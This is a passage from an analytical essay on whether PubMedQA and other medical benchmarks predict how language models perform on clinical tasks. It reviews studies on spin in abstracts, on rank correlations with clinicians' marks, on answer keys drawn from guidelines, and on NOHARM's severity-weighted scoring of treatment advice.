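Yun and colleagues reproduce an abstract about two treatments for advanced breast cancer. The time until the cancer progressed, which was the trial's primary outcome, did not differ significantly between the treatments (p = 0.43). Tumours responded for significantly longer with treatment A, but this was a secondary outcome. The abstract concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" it. PubMedQA's rule for "yes" requires a significant difference in "an outcome", without specifying which one. An annotator asked whether A is more effective than B could therefore choose "yes" under this rule, even though the trial found no significant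 difference in its primary outcome.

Language models are easily influenced by spin. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and Boutron's team had rewritten the other to remove it. The models rated the treatment's likely benefit to patients from 0 to 10, and their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the version with spin. When clinicians and cancer researchers rated the same abstracts in an earlier experiment, the difference was 0.71 points.

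Some change in the ratings was reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes included results that the originals had left out. For example, the breast cancer rewrite added the death rates, which were about the same for both treatments. But the human experts also saw the added results, so these can't easily explain why the models' ratings changed almost five times as much as theirs.

When asked to look for spin, the models identified it correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Even the models that were good at this rated the treatment higher when the abstract contained spin. When the models were prompted to check for spin before rating the treatment, the difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points.

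The effect was weaker, at 1.99 points, in a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties, perhaps because a model rather than a person wrote the neutral versions. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. PubMedQA's labels lean towards the papers' own conclusions, so a model misled by spin may sometimes match the label because of that spin.

### Tests that take their answers from reviews and guidelines

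Some newer tests use systematic reviews or guidelines as their answer key, so that a correct answer is closer to what a doctor should believe. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen) describes the largest, which draws on Cochrane reviews, American Heart Association (AHA) recommendations and longer narrative guidelines. GPT-4o wrote about 21,000 questions and answers from these texts, and human reviewers agreed with 85% of those they checked. In the main test, models answered without seeing the source.

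| Source | Questions | Share with the answer "yes" | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviews | 8,530 | 60.6% | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| AHA recommendations | 2,581 | At least 94%, estimated from the error counts | 94.0% | not given |
| Narrative guidelines | 10,456 | 83.1% | 56.3% | not given |

The shares of questions whose correct answer is "yes" weaken Wang and Chen's conclusion that models do best on structured guidelines. A program that always answered "yes" would match GPT-4o-mini on the Cochrane questions, do about as well on the AHA recommendations and beat it by 27 points on the narrative guidelines. GPT-5 is clearly better than that baseline on the Cochrane questions, but only by 7 points.

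The narrative questions partly explain the low score there. GPT-4o wrote each one from a fragment of about 2,000 characters, and one of them, "is an intervention acceptable due to minimal harm?", is impossible to answer without the text.

The results are more informative about how the models handle the strength of evidence. Of GPT-4o-mini's 158 errors on AHA recommendations, 81 were on recommendations based on limited data, 20 on those based on expert opinion and only three on those with the strongest grade of evidence. These counts also depend on how many recommendations have each grade. GPT-5 correctly identified the quality of a Cochrane review's evidence, on a five-level scale, only 38.8% of the time. It answered "yes" rather than "no evidence" to a question about shoulder surgery for muscular dystrophy, despite writing that no randomised trials existed.

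GPT-5's accuracy on the Cochrane questions rose to about 93% when Wang and Chen gave it the abstract of the right review, including its conclusion. Accuracy was about 75% when they gave it three abstracts from a PubMed search that left out that review. PubMedQA's standard test is more like the first condition, because somebody has already found the relevant paper. A clinician who asks about a drug usually hasn't found it yet, and much of the difficulty is in that search, which PubMedQA doesn't measure.

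MedEvidence, a benchmark from Polzak and colleagues, comes closer to weighing evidence than PubMedQA does. Models are given the studies used in Cochrane reviews and try to match the reviewers' conclusions. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Models with further medical training did no better than the general models they were built on, and mostly did worse.

Accuracy rose with the reviewers' certainty in the evidence and with how well the studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 got 92% right when every study supported the review's answer and 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues infer that models accept what studies report and lack the scepticism of human experts. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not solve the problem.

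However, the contrast between 92% and 41% is partly circular. To decide whether a study agreed with the review, the team had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. If DeepSeek misread the study, the study counted as disagreeing. When a question had only one relevant study, "agreement" meant little more than that DeepSeek could answer the question. The trend across certainty ratings is better evidence because the reviewers assigned those ratings themselves.

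Medical evidence also changes after a model's training ends. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions with the answers "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Cochrane reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and for 512 of those (33%) the verdict changed. In 2011, for instance, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help, but the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against antibiotic resistance.

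Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the 512 questions without giving them any documents. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. The team presents this as consistent reliance on old knowledge, but random guessing among the three possible answers would produce the outdated one 33% of the time. Six models matched the old verdicts slightly better than the new ones, and Llama 3.3 matched the new ones clearly better.

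The claim has better support in the full set of questions, where average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The training data for one model, OLMo 2, is public, and the older reviews appear in it more often. Wang and Chen found no clear effect of publication year, but GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59% for the least cited reviews to 79% for the most cited. How widely people discuss a finding may matter more than its age. This would be a problem for any new trial that overturns a famous result, because the old result has had years to spread.

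PubMedQA can't reveal outdated knowledge, because a model trained without any information about STICS could easily answer the statin item correctly. The answer could even be marked wrong if STICS influenced it.

### From one study to a recommendation

Guideline writers go through several steps between reading a study and recommending a treatment, and the statin question shows what each step adds.

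Systematic reviewers first appraise each study, judging how far to trust it. Cochrane's reviewers accepted only randomised trials, so the 2011 study did not affect their result. They also assessed each trial's risk of bias, which can arise, for example, when patients or staff know who received the drug.

Reviewers then combine the remaining trials, a step called synthesis. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients would develop atrial fibrillation without a statin. Cochrane's risk ratio of 0.87 would lower this to about 17, so roughly 38 patients would have to take a statin to prevent one case, compared with about six in the 2011 study. The confidence interval runs from nearly six fewer cases per 100 patients to one more.

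If the best estimates are right, treating 100 patients prevents two or three cases of atrial fibrillation and causes about five kidney injuries. Both numbers are uncertain. Weighing the benefit against the harm also requires a judgment, which no trial can settle, about how bad a kidney injury is compared with an irregular heartbeat that often resolves without treatment.

Chatterjee and colleagues also compare the drug with the alternatives. They give their strongest class of recommendation to amiodarone, a drug that controls heart rhythm, and the next strongest to beta-blockers and to a small cut in the sac around the heart. Eight of the 15 recommendations are in a weaker class for areas of uncertainty and limited data. Stefano Schena, who co-led the work, says in a statement from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons that the discussions helped the panel "recognize how limited the evidence truly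 is" for many common treatments.

Finally, a doctor has to decide whether the recommendation fits the patient. STICS excluded people whose kidneys were already working poorly, so it provides no direct evidence about the patients whom a kidney injury would harm most. Chatterjee and colleagues call individual risk assessment "essential" because the treatments have side effects.

PubMedQA tests whether a model can find out what a study reported, a skill that comes before most of this work. A developer can't learn from a 2019 label whether the model would have excluded the 2011 study, noticed the kidney injuries or preferred amiodarone.

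### Does a superseded paper make the label wrong?

A defender of PubMedQA can accept all of this and still say that the statin label is correct. Jin and colleagues write in their annotation criteria that a "yes" is "not universal but context-dependent", so the label applies to the statin paper's own results. Those results came from 203 patients at one hospital between 2004 and 2007, and STICS did not change them.

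This rule also helps systematic reviewers, who need an accurate record of every study, including those that turned out to be misleading. If a program given the 2011 abstract reported "no" because of STICS, the reviewers would have a false record of the older study and would in effect count STICS twice. A label tied to one paper also does not go out of date, whereas a new Cochrane review can make part of the answer key in *Facts Fade Fast* obsolete.

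The defence works for the statin item and probably for most of the others, but not where spin led the annotators to a label that misrepresents the paper's own main result. It also limits what anyone can claim from a PubMedQA score, because if "yes" means only that a paper reported a difference, a correct answer is not evidence that the model can identify effective treatments.

Reading the label as advice is a mistake, but an easy one to make, because "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation?" sounds like a question about medicine in general. A tester could avoid the confusion by asking both whether patients on statins had less atrial fibrillation in this study and whether a surgeon should start a statin to prevent it, with the second answer taken from current reviews and guidelines. On present evidence, a good model would answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

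## Correlation studies: do scores predict performance on clinical tasks?

PubMedQA scores could help a hospital choose a model, even though no item describes a patient, if models with higher scores also gave better answers about patients. Researchers can check this by scoring the same models on PubMedQA and on a clinical task, but few have done so. In the most direct study, which covered 19 models from 2023, PubMedQA scores had almost no relationship with how clinicians marked the same models' answers about patient records.

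### How a correlation study works

A correlation study scores the same models on the benchmark and on a clinical task, called the criterion. The criterion score can be a measure such as the share of a model's answers that doctors mark as correct. A rank correlation then measures how similarly the two scores rank the models. The two common versions both range from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relationship) to −1 (the reverse order).

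- *Spearman's ρ* uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. With n models and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).
- *Kendall's τ* uses pairs of models. It is the share of pairs that have the same order on both tests, minus the share that have opposite orders.

Suppose four models rank A, B, C, D on the benchmark and B, A, C, D with clinicians. Two models each move one place, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs keep the same order and one doesn't, so Kendall's τ = 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67.

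With few models, a high correlation can arise by chance. For seven models, ρ has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, while for 19 models about 0.46 is enough.

The correlation can also be misleadingly high when the models tested differ widely in ability. Suppose a researcher tests five weak models and five strong ones. Every strong model beats every weak one on both tests, but within each group the two rankings are unrelated (ρ = 0). Over all ten models, ρ is still 0.76, yet the benchmark would not help a hospital choose among the five strong models.

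### PubMedQA and clinicians' marks

The most direct evidence comes from *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 962 questions about discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. GPT-4 drafted the questions and three clinicians revised them. The team wanted to show that a model's score on this benchmark is a good substitute for clinicians' judgement of the model, and ran the same check on PubMedQA and other benchmarks for comparison.

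For the criterion, the team used 300 questions that other medical experts had asked while reading real discharge summaries. One expert, for example, read that a patient had developed atrial fibrillation and asked whether anyone had treated it. Three clinicians took 100 questions each and marked all 19 models' answers as correct or incorrect. Although they marked different questions, their rankings of the models agreed closely (ρ from 0.85 to 0.95), so the criterion was consistent enough for a good benchmark to match.

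These are the Spearman correlations between several benchmarks and each clinician's marks:

| Benchmark | Content | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRNoteQA, written answers | Discharge summaries | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| EHRNoteQA, multiple choice | Discharge summaries | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| MMLU, six subjects | Medicine and biology | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
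| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| MedQA | US licensing exams | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

PubMedQA scores had the lowest correlation with the clinicians' rankings of the models of all the benchmarks compared, below even school mathematics. Averaged over the clinicians, the Spearman correlation was 0.12 and the Kendall correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.78 and 0.62 for EHRNoteQA. EHRNoteQA scores put about 81% of pairs of models in the same order as the clinicians did, compared with about 54% for PubMedQA and 50% expected by chance.

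MPT-30b-Instruct had the second-highest PubMedQA score, 68.0%, but the clinicians marked only 22%, 28% and 41% of its answers as correct. Mistral-7b-Instruct had the lowest PubMedQA score, 51.0%, but the clinicians marked 55%, 55% and 59% of its answers as correct.

The correlation of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.35 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship is still possible. For clinician A, leaving out MPT-30b-Instruct raises ρ from 0.12 to 0.27, and leaving out Llama2-70b-chat as well raises it to 0.44. There is no good reason to drop these two models, but a result that depends so much on two out of 19 can't establish whether scores predict performance on clinical tasks.

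The models' poor performance on PubMedQA is a likelier cause than sampling error. Always answering "yes" would score 55.2%. Three models scored lower than that, and only four beat it by more than ten points. Scores in this range may depend heavily on how readily a model answers "yes", which has little to do with how well it reads a patient's notes. Sampling error in the PubMedQA scores is too small to be the main cause, because the standard error on 500 items is about 2 points near 60% accuracy, while the best and worst models are 18 points apart.

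The 19 models are also old, all released in 2023. The study left out OpenAI's models because some of the comparison benchmarks had no published scores for them. Current models score around 80% on PubMedQA, so their scores may reflect reading ability more than the older models' scores did. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models.

Kweon and colleagues were validating their own benchmark, EHRNoteQA, which had an advantage over every other test in the table because its questions and the criterion's both concern discharge summaries from the same family of hospital databases. That advantage doesn't explain why PubMedQA ranked below the medical exams, which don't involve discharge summaries either. If anything, PubMedQA should have ranked above the exams, because, like the criterion, it requires a model to answer from a given text.

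The criterion covers only part of clinical decision support, because the clinicians judged whether a model had correctly answered a question about the record, and most such questions don't ask what treatment the patient should have next. A benchmark could therefore predict the clinicians' judgments well but predict the quality of treatment advice poorly.

### Exam questions matched to real patients

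Alaa and colleagues ran a more ambitious experiment, though with the licensing exam questions of MedQA instead of PubMedQA. They took the correct answer to each question, either a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic hospital for patients whose doctors had written it in the "Assessment and Plan" section of a progress note. They matched each question to ten such cases, then tested seven models on both the questions and the real cases.

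The team's main measure, α, is the probability that a model is right on a real case if it answered the matching exam question correctly. A perfect predictor would have an α close to 1. The measured values ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4 to 0.56 for Llama 3.

α is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is right on real cases after a wrong exam answer. Alaa and colleagues don't report that rate, but it can be estimated from the figures they do report, since every question has the same number of cases. The last column below shows the estimates.

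| Model | MedQA | Real cases, overall | Real cases after a right exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
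| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer "does not strongly predict" real performance. But for four of the seven models, a correct answer more than doubled the chance of being right on a matching case. A single model's exam answers are therefore some indication of which drugs and diagnoses it can handle.

Across the seven models, MedQA scores did not predict performance on real cases. The rank correlation is about −0.04, although the paper describes a "modest correlation" between the two. PMY MedLlama ranked first on MedQA but was only average on real cases, while Llama 3 ranked sixth on MedQA and first on real cases.

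GPT-4 accounts for part of the weak correlation. Alaa and colleagues mention that it often failed to respond to the real notes, and its 28% probably counts those failures as errors. A model may fail to respond because it is cautious or has hit a technical limit, neither of which means it lacks medical knowledge. Without GPT-4, the correlation rises to about 0.12, still close to zero. With six or seven models, the comparison could have detected only a very strong relationship.

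Differences in the task can also explain at least part of the fall in accuracy from exam to real cases. MedQA offers a list of possible answers and the real cases did not, and all the models did worse on MedQA when the team gave them more options. The real notes also contained many more medical concepts than the exam vignettes, most of them probably irrelevant to the decision. The team accepts that a shared drug or diagnosis may not be the best way to match an exam question with a patient.

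*A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that a benchmark may "rank models in the wrong order" for clinical tasks. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this can happen, but it is too small to show how often, and it has no direct bearing on PubMedQA.

Researchers could adapt the design to PubMedQA's treatment questions by finding patients whose doctors faced the choice in the question and asking each model what to do. Independent experts would have to judge each answer against current evidence, which would make the study expensive. The doctors' own decisions would be a poor standard. A hospital's records from 2012, for example, might well show patients starting statins before bypass surgery, and a model that copied those doctors would get credit for advice that a later trial undermined.

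### Why lower scores on practice tests don't settle it

The most quoted evidence against benchmark scores is a comparison of averages. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, which they classed as 21 tests of knowledge, 15 of practice and 3 hybrids. They report that leading models score 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests, and conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

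The review contains no correlations, and a gap between average scores doesn't show whether one test predicts another. If every model scored 30 points lower on a practice test than on a knowledge test, the two scores would correlate perfectly, and the knowledge test could be used to choose between models because it would rank them in the same order as the practice test. The gap does show that a hospital shouldn't assume a model scoring 88% on an exam will make 88% of clinical decisions correctly.

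The size of the gap is uncertain. A more detailed table in the same review gives best scores of 78.6% on MedQA, 72.4% on MedMCQA and 69.2% on a Spanish exam, all well below the headline range of 84% to 90%. The best score on one of the practice tests, in which models carry out tasks in a simulated record system, was 69.7%, so the exam and practice ranges overlap. The practice tests also vary in difficulty. The best model scored 45.8% on DiagnosisArena, a set of hard cases from medical journals, but practising physicians averaged 20% on the same cases. Gong and colleagues express low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks because the tests used different measures and different versions of the models.

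PubMedQA is one of the three hybrids. Gong and colleagues say it tests whether a model can evaluate the quality of research, recognise a study's limitations and turn findings into recommendations. As the statin item showed, PubMedQA's scoring gives no credit for any of these. The review also lists the best PubMedQA score as 60% to 70%, although the official leaderboard had reached 82.0% almost two years before the review's search ended. The review therefore makes PubMedQA look more clinical and more difficult than it is.

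### What should count as the clinical task

A correlation is only as informative as the tasks chosen to represent clinical decision support. One existing set is the MedHELM suite, which Stanford's research centre CRFM helped to build and which sorts 121 medical tasks into five categories. When 29 clinicians were asked to place each group of tasks in a category, they agreed with the designers 96.7% of the time. All but three of them worked at Stanford, so clinicians elsewhere might categorise the tasks differently.

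MedHELM classifies PubMedQA under "Medical Research Assistance", not "Clinical Decision Support". It defines research assistance as analysing data and literature "to advance medical knowledge", which it assigns to researchers and epidemiologists. It defines clinical decision support as analysing "patient-specific data" to give clinicians recommendations, with tasks that include checking drug interactions and screening for contraindications.

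The answer format does not explain PubMedQA's placement, because a computer can mark at least two of MedHELM's ten benchmarks for clinical decision support just as easily. In one, CLEAR, a model also answers yes, no or maybe, but it has to decide from a patient's notes whether the patient has a particular condition. In the other, it has to determine whether a doctor's note records any monitoring of side effects from ADHD medication.

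MedHELM is another good place to look for the missing correlation, because its team ran nine models on all 35 benchmarks. The published summaries compare the categories only by average scores. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average in both research assistance (0.75) and clinical decision support (0.76), which is consistent with a correlation. But the research average also covers five other benchmarks, including one on writing database queries and one on spotting racial bias, so it is weak evidence about PubMedQA.

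Someone with the full results could correlate PubMedQA with the ten decision-support benchmarks directly. Nine models would give only a rough estimate, and their PubMedQA scores would be hard to tell apart reliably. CRFM calculates that two models must differ by about 3.7 points on PubMedQA for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many pairs of good models are closer than that, so their order on PubMedQA is partly due to chance, which makes it a weaker predictor of their performance on other tasks.

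The clinical tests also have gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 health questions from the public in six benchmarks. The six include HealthBench, which is often used as the clinical criterion, and a set of search questions from MultiMedQA, but not PubMedQA. Only 5.5% of the questions were about managing a chronic disease, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Of all the questions, 4.6% mentioned a patient over 65 and 0.6% included text copied from a medical record.

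Questions to a chatbot and visits to a doctor are not quite comparable, since people may well ask a chatbot about different things, but the numbers still matter for anyone planning a correlation study. Adjusting the dose of a blood-pressure drug over several months, in an older patient who takes six other medicines, is ordinary clinical work, yet it is almost absent from these tests. Even if a benchmark correlated well with all six tests, we would have no evidence that it predicts how a model handles that patient.

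Rajkomar and colleagues examine content validity. They describe their claim as "deliberately upstream" of whether models do worse on the missing topics, and they present no evidence that a model that does well on the common questions does badly on the rare ones.

### Rankings that change with the test

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable model rankings can be even when one team writes all the questions. The study tested ten current models at three levels. The first level has 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations. The second has 852 short scenarios, each with a clear clinical question and all the facts needed to answer it. The third has 365 real laboratory reports with little background and no question about a specific problem, so the model has to notice what is wrong before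 it can suggest anything.

The models answered 97.5% to 99.7% of the guideline questions correctly. They earned 29% to 66% of the available points on the short scenarios and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports.

The order of the models also changed between the two harder levels:

| Model | Rank on short scenarios | Rank on laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (medical) | 1 | 2 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2 | 7 |
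| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 4 | 3 |
| OpenEvidence (medical) | 7 | 1 |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two levels was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.73. With an interval this wide, the true correlation could be fairly strong or even negative. Even so, a hospital that chose Qwen3.8-Max for its results on the scenarios would have ended up with the second-worst model for interpreting laboratory reports.

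Scores on the guideline questions could not predict performance on either of the harder levels, because the ten models differed by at most seven questions out of 319. The correlations with the harder levels were −0.18 and −0.40, which Zhao and colleagues rightly treat as uninformative. The leading PubMedQA scores are lower but also close together, so a correlation study limited to the leading models could easily find no relationship even if one existed.

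On the laboratory task, models earned an average of 77% of the points for picking out the important information in a report but only 16% for recommending what to do next. The best model at recommendations, GPT-5.6-sol, earned only 25%. Of the task's steps, picking out information is the closest to what PubMedQA tests, which is finding the key comparison in an abstract.

These low scores need careful interpretation. The models had to match what physicians in China had specified, so advice that followed an equivalent international guideline may have earned no points. All the material was in Chinese, and longer answers scored higher. No doctors took the test, so it is unknown what a good human score would be.

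Zhao and colleagues place their results in a dispute over whether general-purpose models are better than tools made for medicine. Vishwanath and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that general-purpose models did better on medical benchmarks. Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati replied that the benchmarks were too limited to support that conclusion. Feng and colleagues then found that a specialised tool ranked first on real questions clinicians had asked while treating patients, as judged by graders from the matching specialties.

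The two medical systems in Zhao and colleagues' test, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, took the first two places overall, which seems to favour specialised systems. But OpenEvidence was only 0.3 percentage points ahead of Kimi-K3, a general model, and came seventh on the short scenarios. The team also had to use OpenEvidence through its website, while they accessed most of the other models through APIs. The dispute is partly about which test resembles a clinician's work, so another high score on a benchmark like PubMedQA would not help resolve it.

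### The general-ability argument

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a test's content matters less than these results suggest. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at almost everything, so almost any reasonable test will rank them above weaker ones. PubMedQA could therefore predict clinical performance by measuring general ability, even though it contains no patient cases.

There is good evidence for the premise. In the Medmarks suite, Warner and colleagues ranked models by win rate, a weighted share of each model's comparisons with other models that it won. On tasks with exact answers, the average win rate rose steadily with size, from 0.37 for the smallest group of models to 0.65 for commercial models offered online. In EHRNoteQA, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, correlated at about 0.68 with clinicians' marks on questions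 about patient records.

EHRNoteQA also weakens this argument for PubMedQA. If general ability is what connects benchmarks with clinical work, PubMedQA measured it very badly in that sample. And if a test of misconceptions predicts clinicians' marks better than a test of medical abstracts does, a hospital that only wants to measure general ability has no reason to choose PubMedQA.

General ability is also least helpful for choosing between models of similar strength, which is where a buyer most needs help. Medmarks has a second set of tasks with open-ended answers, which other models grade. Among the eight large models that appear in the published rankings for both sets, the rank correlation between the two sets is about −0.14. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first of all the models on the exact-answer tasks but eighth on the open-ended ones. Adding four smaller models from the open-ended ranking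 raises the correlation to about 0.5, entirely because the smaller models do worse on both sets. Both figures are rough with so few models, but the pattern is the same as in the example of five weak and five strong models.

Even a benchmark that correlated perfectly with clinical performance would only rank models. It couldn't show that a model is good enough to certify for use, because the ranking and the correlation would stay the same if every model's clinical score fell by 20 points. In the EHRNoteQA study, Platypus2-70b-Instruct ranked first of 19 models with all three clinicians, scoring 77%, 75% and 88%, but about one in five of its answers about patients was wrong.

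Mistakes that all models make are a particular danger because they can't affect a ranking. Jiang and colleagues describe a study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios and 184 marking criteria, weighted by importance. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria, but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. More than half of the critical criteria were met by none of the models. A test of only those criteria would give every model zero, so its scores would have no correlation with PubMedQA or anything else, but a hospital would learn more about safety from it than from any ranking.

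General ability may also fail to carry over to particular clinical skills. Medical schools use script concordance tests to measure how well someone judges how far new information should change a clinical opinion, with a panel of experts setting the standard. Jiang and colleagues report that ten leading models, including those trained to reason at length, did much worse on 750 such items than on multiple-choice exams. The models tended to choose extreme changes of opinion and seldom answered that the new information made no difference, much as they tend to avoid answering "maybe" on PubMedQA.

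A hospital with twenty candidate models could still use general ability to make a shortlist, since a model that does badly on several unrelated benchmarks is probably not worth a trial. For the rest, the hospital needs to set a pass mark on cases like its own and count harmful errors, as specialists do in the NOHARM study of treatment advice. It also needs evidence from trials that clinicians make better decisions with the model than without it.

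## Expert review of drug and treatment advice

Accuracy on PubMedQA counts all wrong answers equally. In medicine, some mistakes are far more dangerous than others, so two models with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in safety.

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions of the form "Should this patient take this drug?" and get 80 right. Model A's 20 mistakes are all "yes" to a drug that would harm the patient, while Model B's are all "maybe" about a drug the patient needs. The penalties in this table are invented and in arbitrary units.

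| Model | What follows each mistake | Cost of each | Total for 20 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The patient takes a harmful drug | 10 | 200 |
| B, if a pharmacist checks every "maybe" | A short delay | 1 | 20 |
| B, if nobody checks | The patient goes without a needed drug | 15 | 300 |

Models A and B both have an accuracy of 80%, whether or not a pharmacist checks their answers. Model A does ten times as much harm as Model B when a pharmacist is checking, but Model B is more dangerous without that check.

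Model A makes errors of commission: it recommends something inappropriate. Model B's answers become errors of omission if nobody follows them up, because they leave out something the patient needs. To measure either kind of error, researchers need experts to judge what a model recommends and how much harm could follow.

### How NOHARM weighs errors

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that does this, and they expanded it in 2026. It contains 100 real electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties. In each one, a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice about a patient. The 2026 version adds 1,000 variants of these cases to test whether a model's advice stays sound when the case description changes.

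The model reads the case and writes a management plan in its own words. For each case, the team had already drawn up a list of plausible options, such as ordering a blood test, starting an antibiotic at a stated dose or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every option. With 4,249 options, that makes 12,747 ratings. They used a nine-point scale that combines appropriateness with the severity of possible harm:

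| Rating | Judgment | Harm at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inappropriate | Severe, if the patient receives it |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Moderate, if the patient receives it |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Mild, if the patient receives it |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | None counted |
| 7 | Appropriate | Mild, if the plan leaves it out |
| 8 | Appropriate | Moderate, if the plan leaves it out |
| 9 | Appropriate | Severe, if the plan leaves it out |

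An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe; otherwise it gets a lower grade. A grading model then checks which of the options each plan contains. Its matches agree closely with physicians' matches (kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these numbers because the ranking of the models barely changed under similar weights. The weights are not an estimate of how much worse a severe harm is for a patient.

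Severity-weighted recall is the share of the needed care that a plan includes, and severity-weighted precision is the share of the plan's recommendations that are appropriate. In both measures, the weights make a high-stakes action count for more than a minor one.

In a simplified case, a patient needs an urgent test (weight 24), a change of drug (8) and a follow-up call (1). A model recommends the drug change and the call, omits the test, and adds a second drug that could do moderate harm (8). Ordinary recall and precision are both 2/3. Weighted recall is only 9/33, or 27%, because the omitted test had the largest weight. Weighted precision is 9/17, or 53%. Weighting lowers the F1 score from 0.67 to 0.36.

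### Severe errors are mostly omissions

The 2026 results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had at least one potentially severe error. Offering every patient only reassurance would have led to such an error in 37% of cases. All the systems were therefore safer than doing nothing, though the worst made potentially severe errors about two-thirds as often.

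That 37% is a reason not to treat caution as safety. A model that hedged on every question would make no errors of commission but would still do worse than every system tested, unless someone else supplied the missing advice.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, partly because of how the benchmark works. In the 2025 version, omissions made up 64% of the severe errors made by a program that picked options at random, compared with 77% for the models. A grader may also count an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. Some of the omissions probably reflect how a tester phrased the request, since general-purpose models needed instructions to give their best answers, while the clinical tools did not. Even so, the models left out important actions more often than random picking would explain.

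One case shows why a closed question can't detect these errors. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy. Her next dose is due in two weeks. She wants to continue treatment, and her doctor asks whether she can.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised holding off on the next dose, talking to the patient's oncologist, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist and running blood tests. It also listed symptoms for which she should go to an emergency department. The grader found no errors in this answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving drugs to prevent another reaction, then going ahead with a slower infusion.

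The yes/no question "Is it safe to give the next dose as planned?" would probably catch Gemini's mistake. It would not show whether a model that answered "no" would also have suggested the allergy referral without being prompted. A separate question about the referral would not show this either, because it would have to mention the referral.

PubMedQA's questions name the intervention. A model asked whether statins reduce atrial fibrillation may wrongly reject statins, but it doesn't have to suggest them itself. The format can therefore reveal some errors of commission and a few omissions in which a model rejects a good treatment, but not omissions in which the model would never have raised the treatment.

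PubMedQA also gives a model few chances to say anything dangerous. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had one small model, Ministral-14B, answer 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Five models then scored the answers for seven kinds of harm, including misinformation and loss of privacy. They flagged 2.9% of the PubMedQA answers as critical, compared with 9.0% for the Indian entrance exams and 13.4% for the US licensing questions. (The match with NOHARM's lowest figure is a coincidence.)

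No clinician judged these answers, and Ministral was one of the five jurors for its own answers, so the percentages are poor estimates of real harm. The order is still plausible, because answers about what a study found rarely contain recommendations. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also left out 151 empty responses, all to exam questions, although an empty response would be an omission for a doctor waiting for advice.

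### Physicians with and without a model

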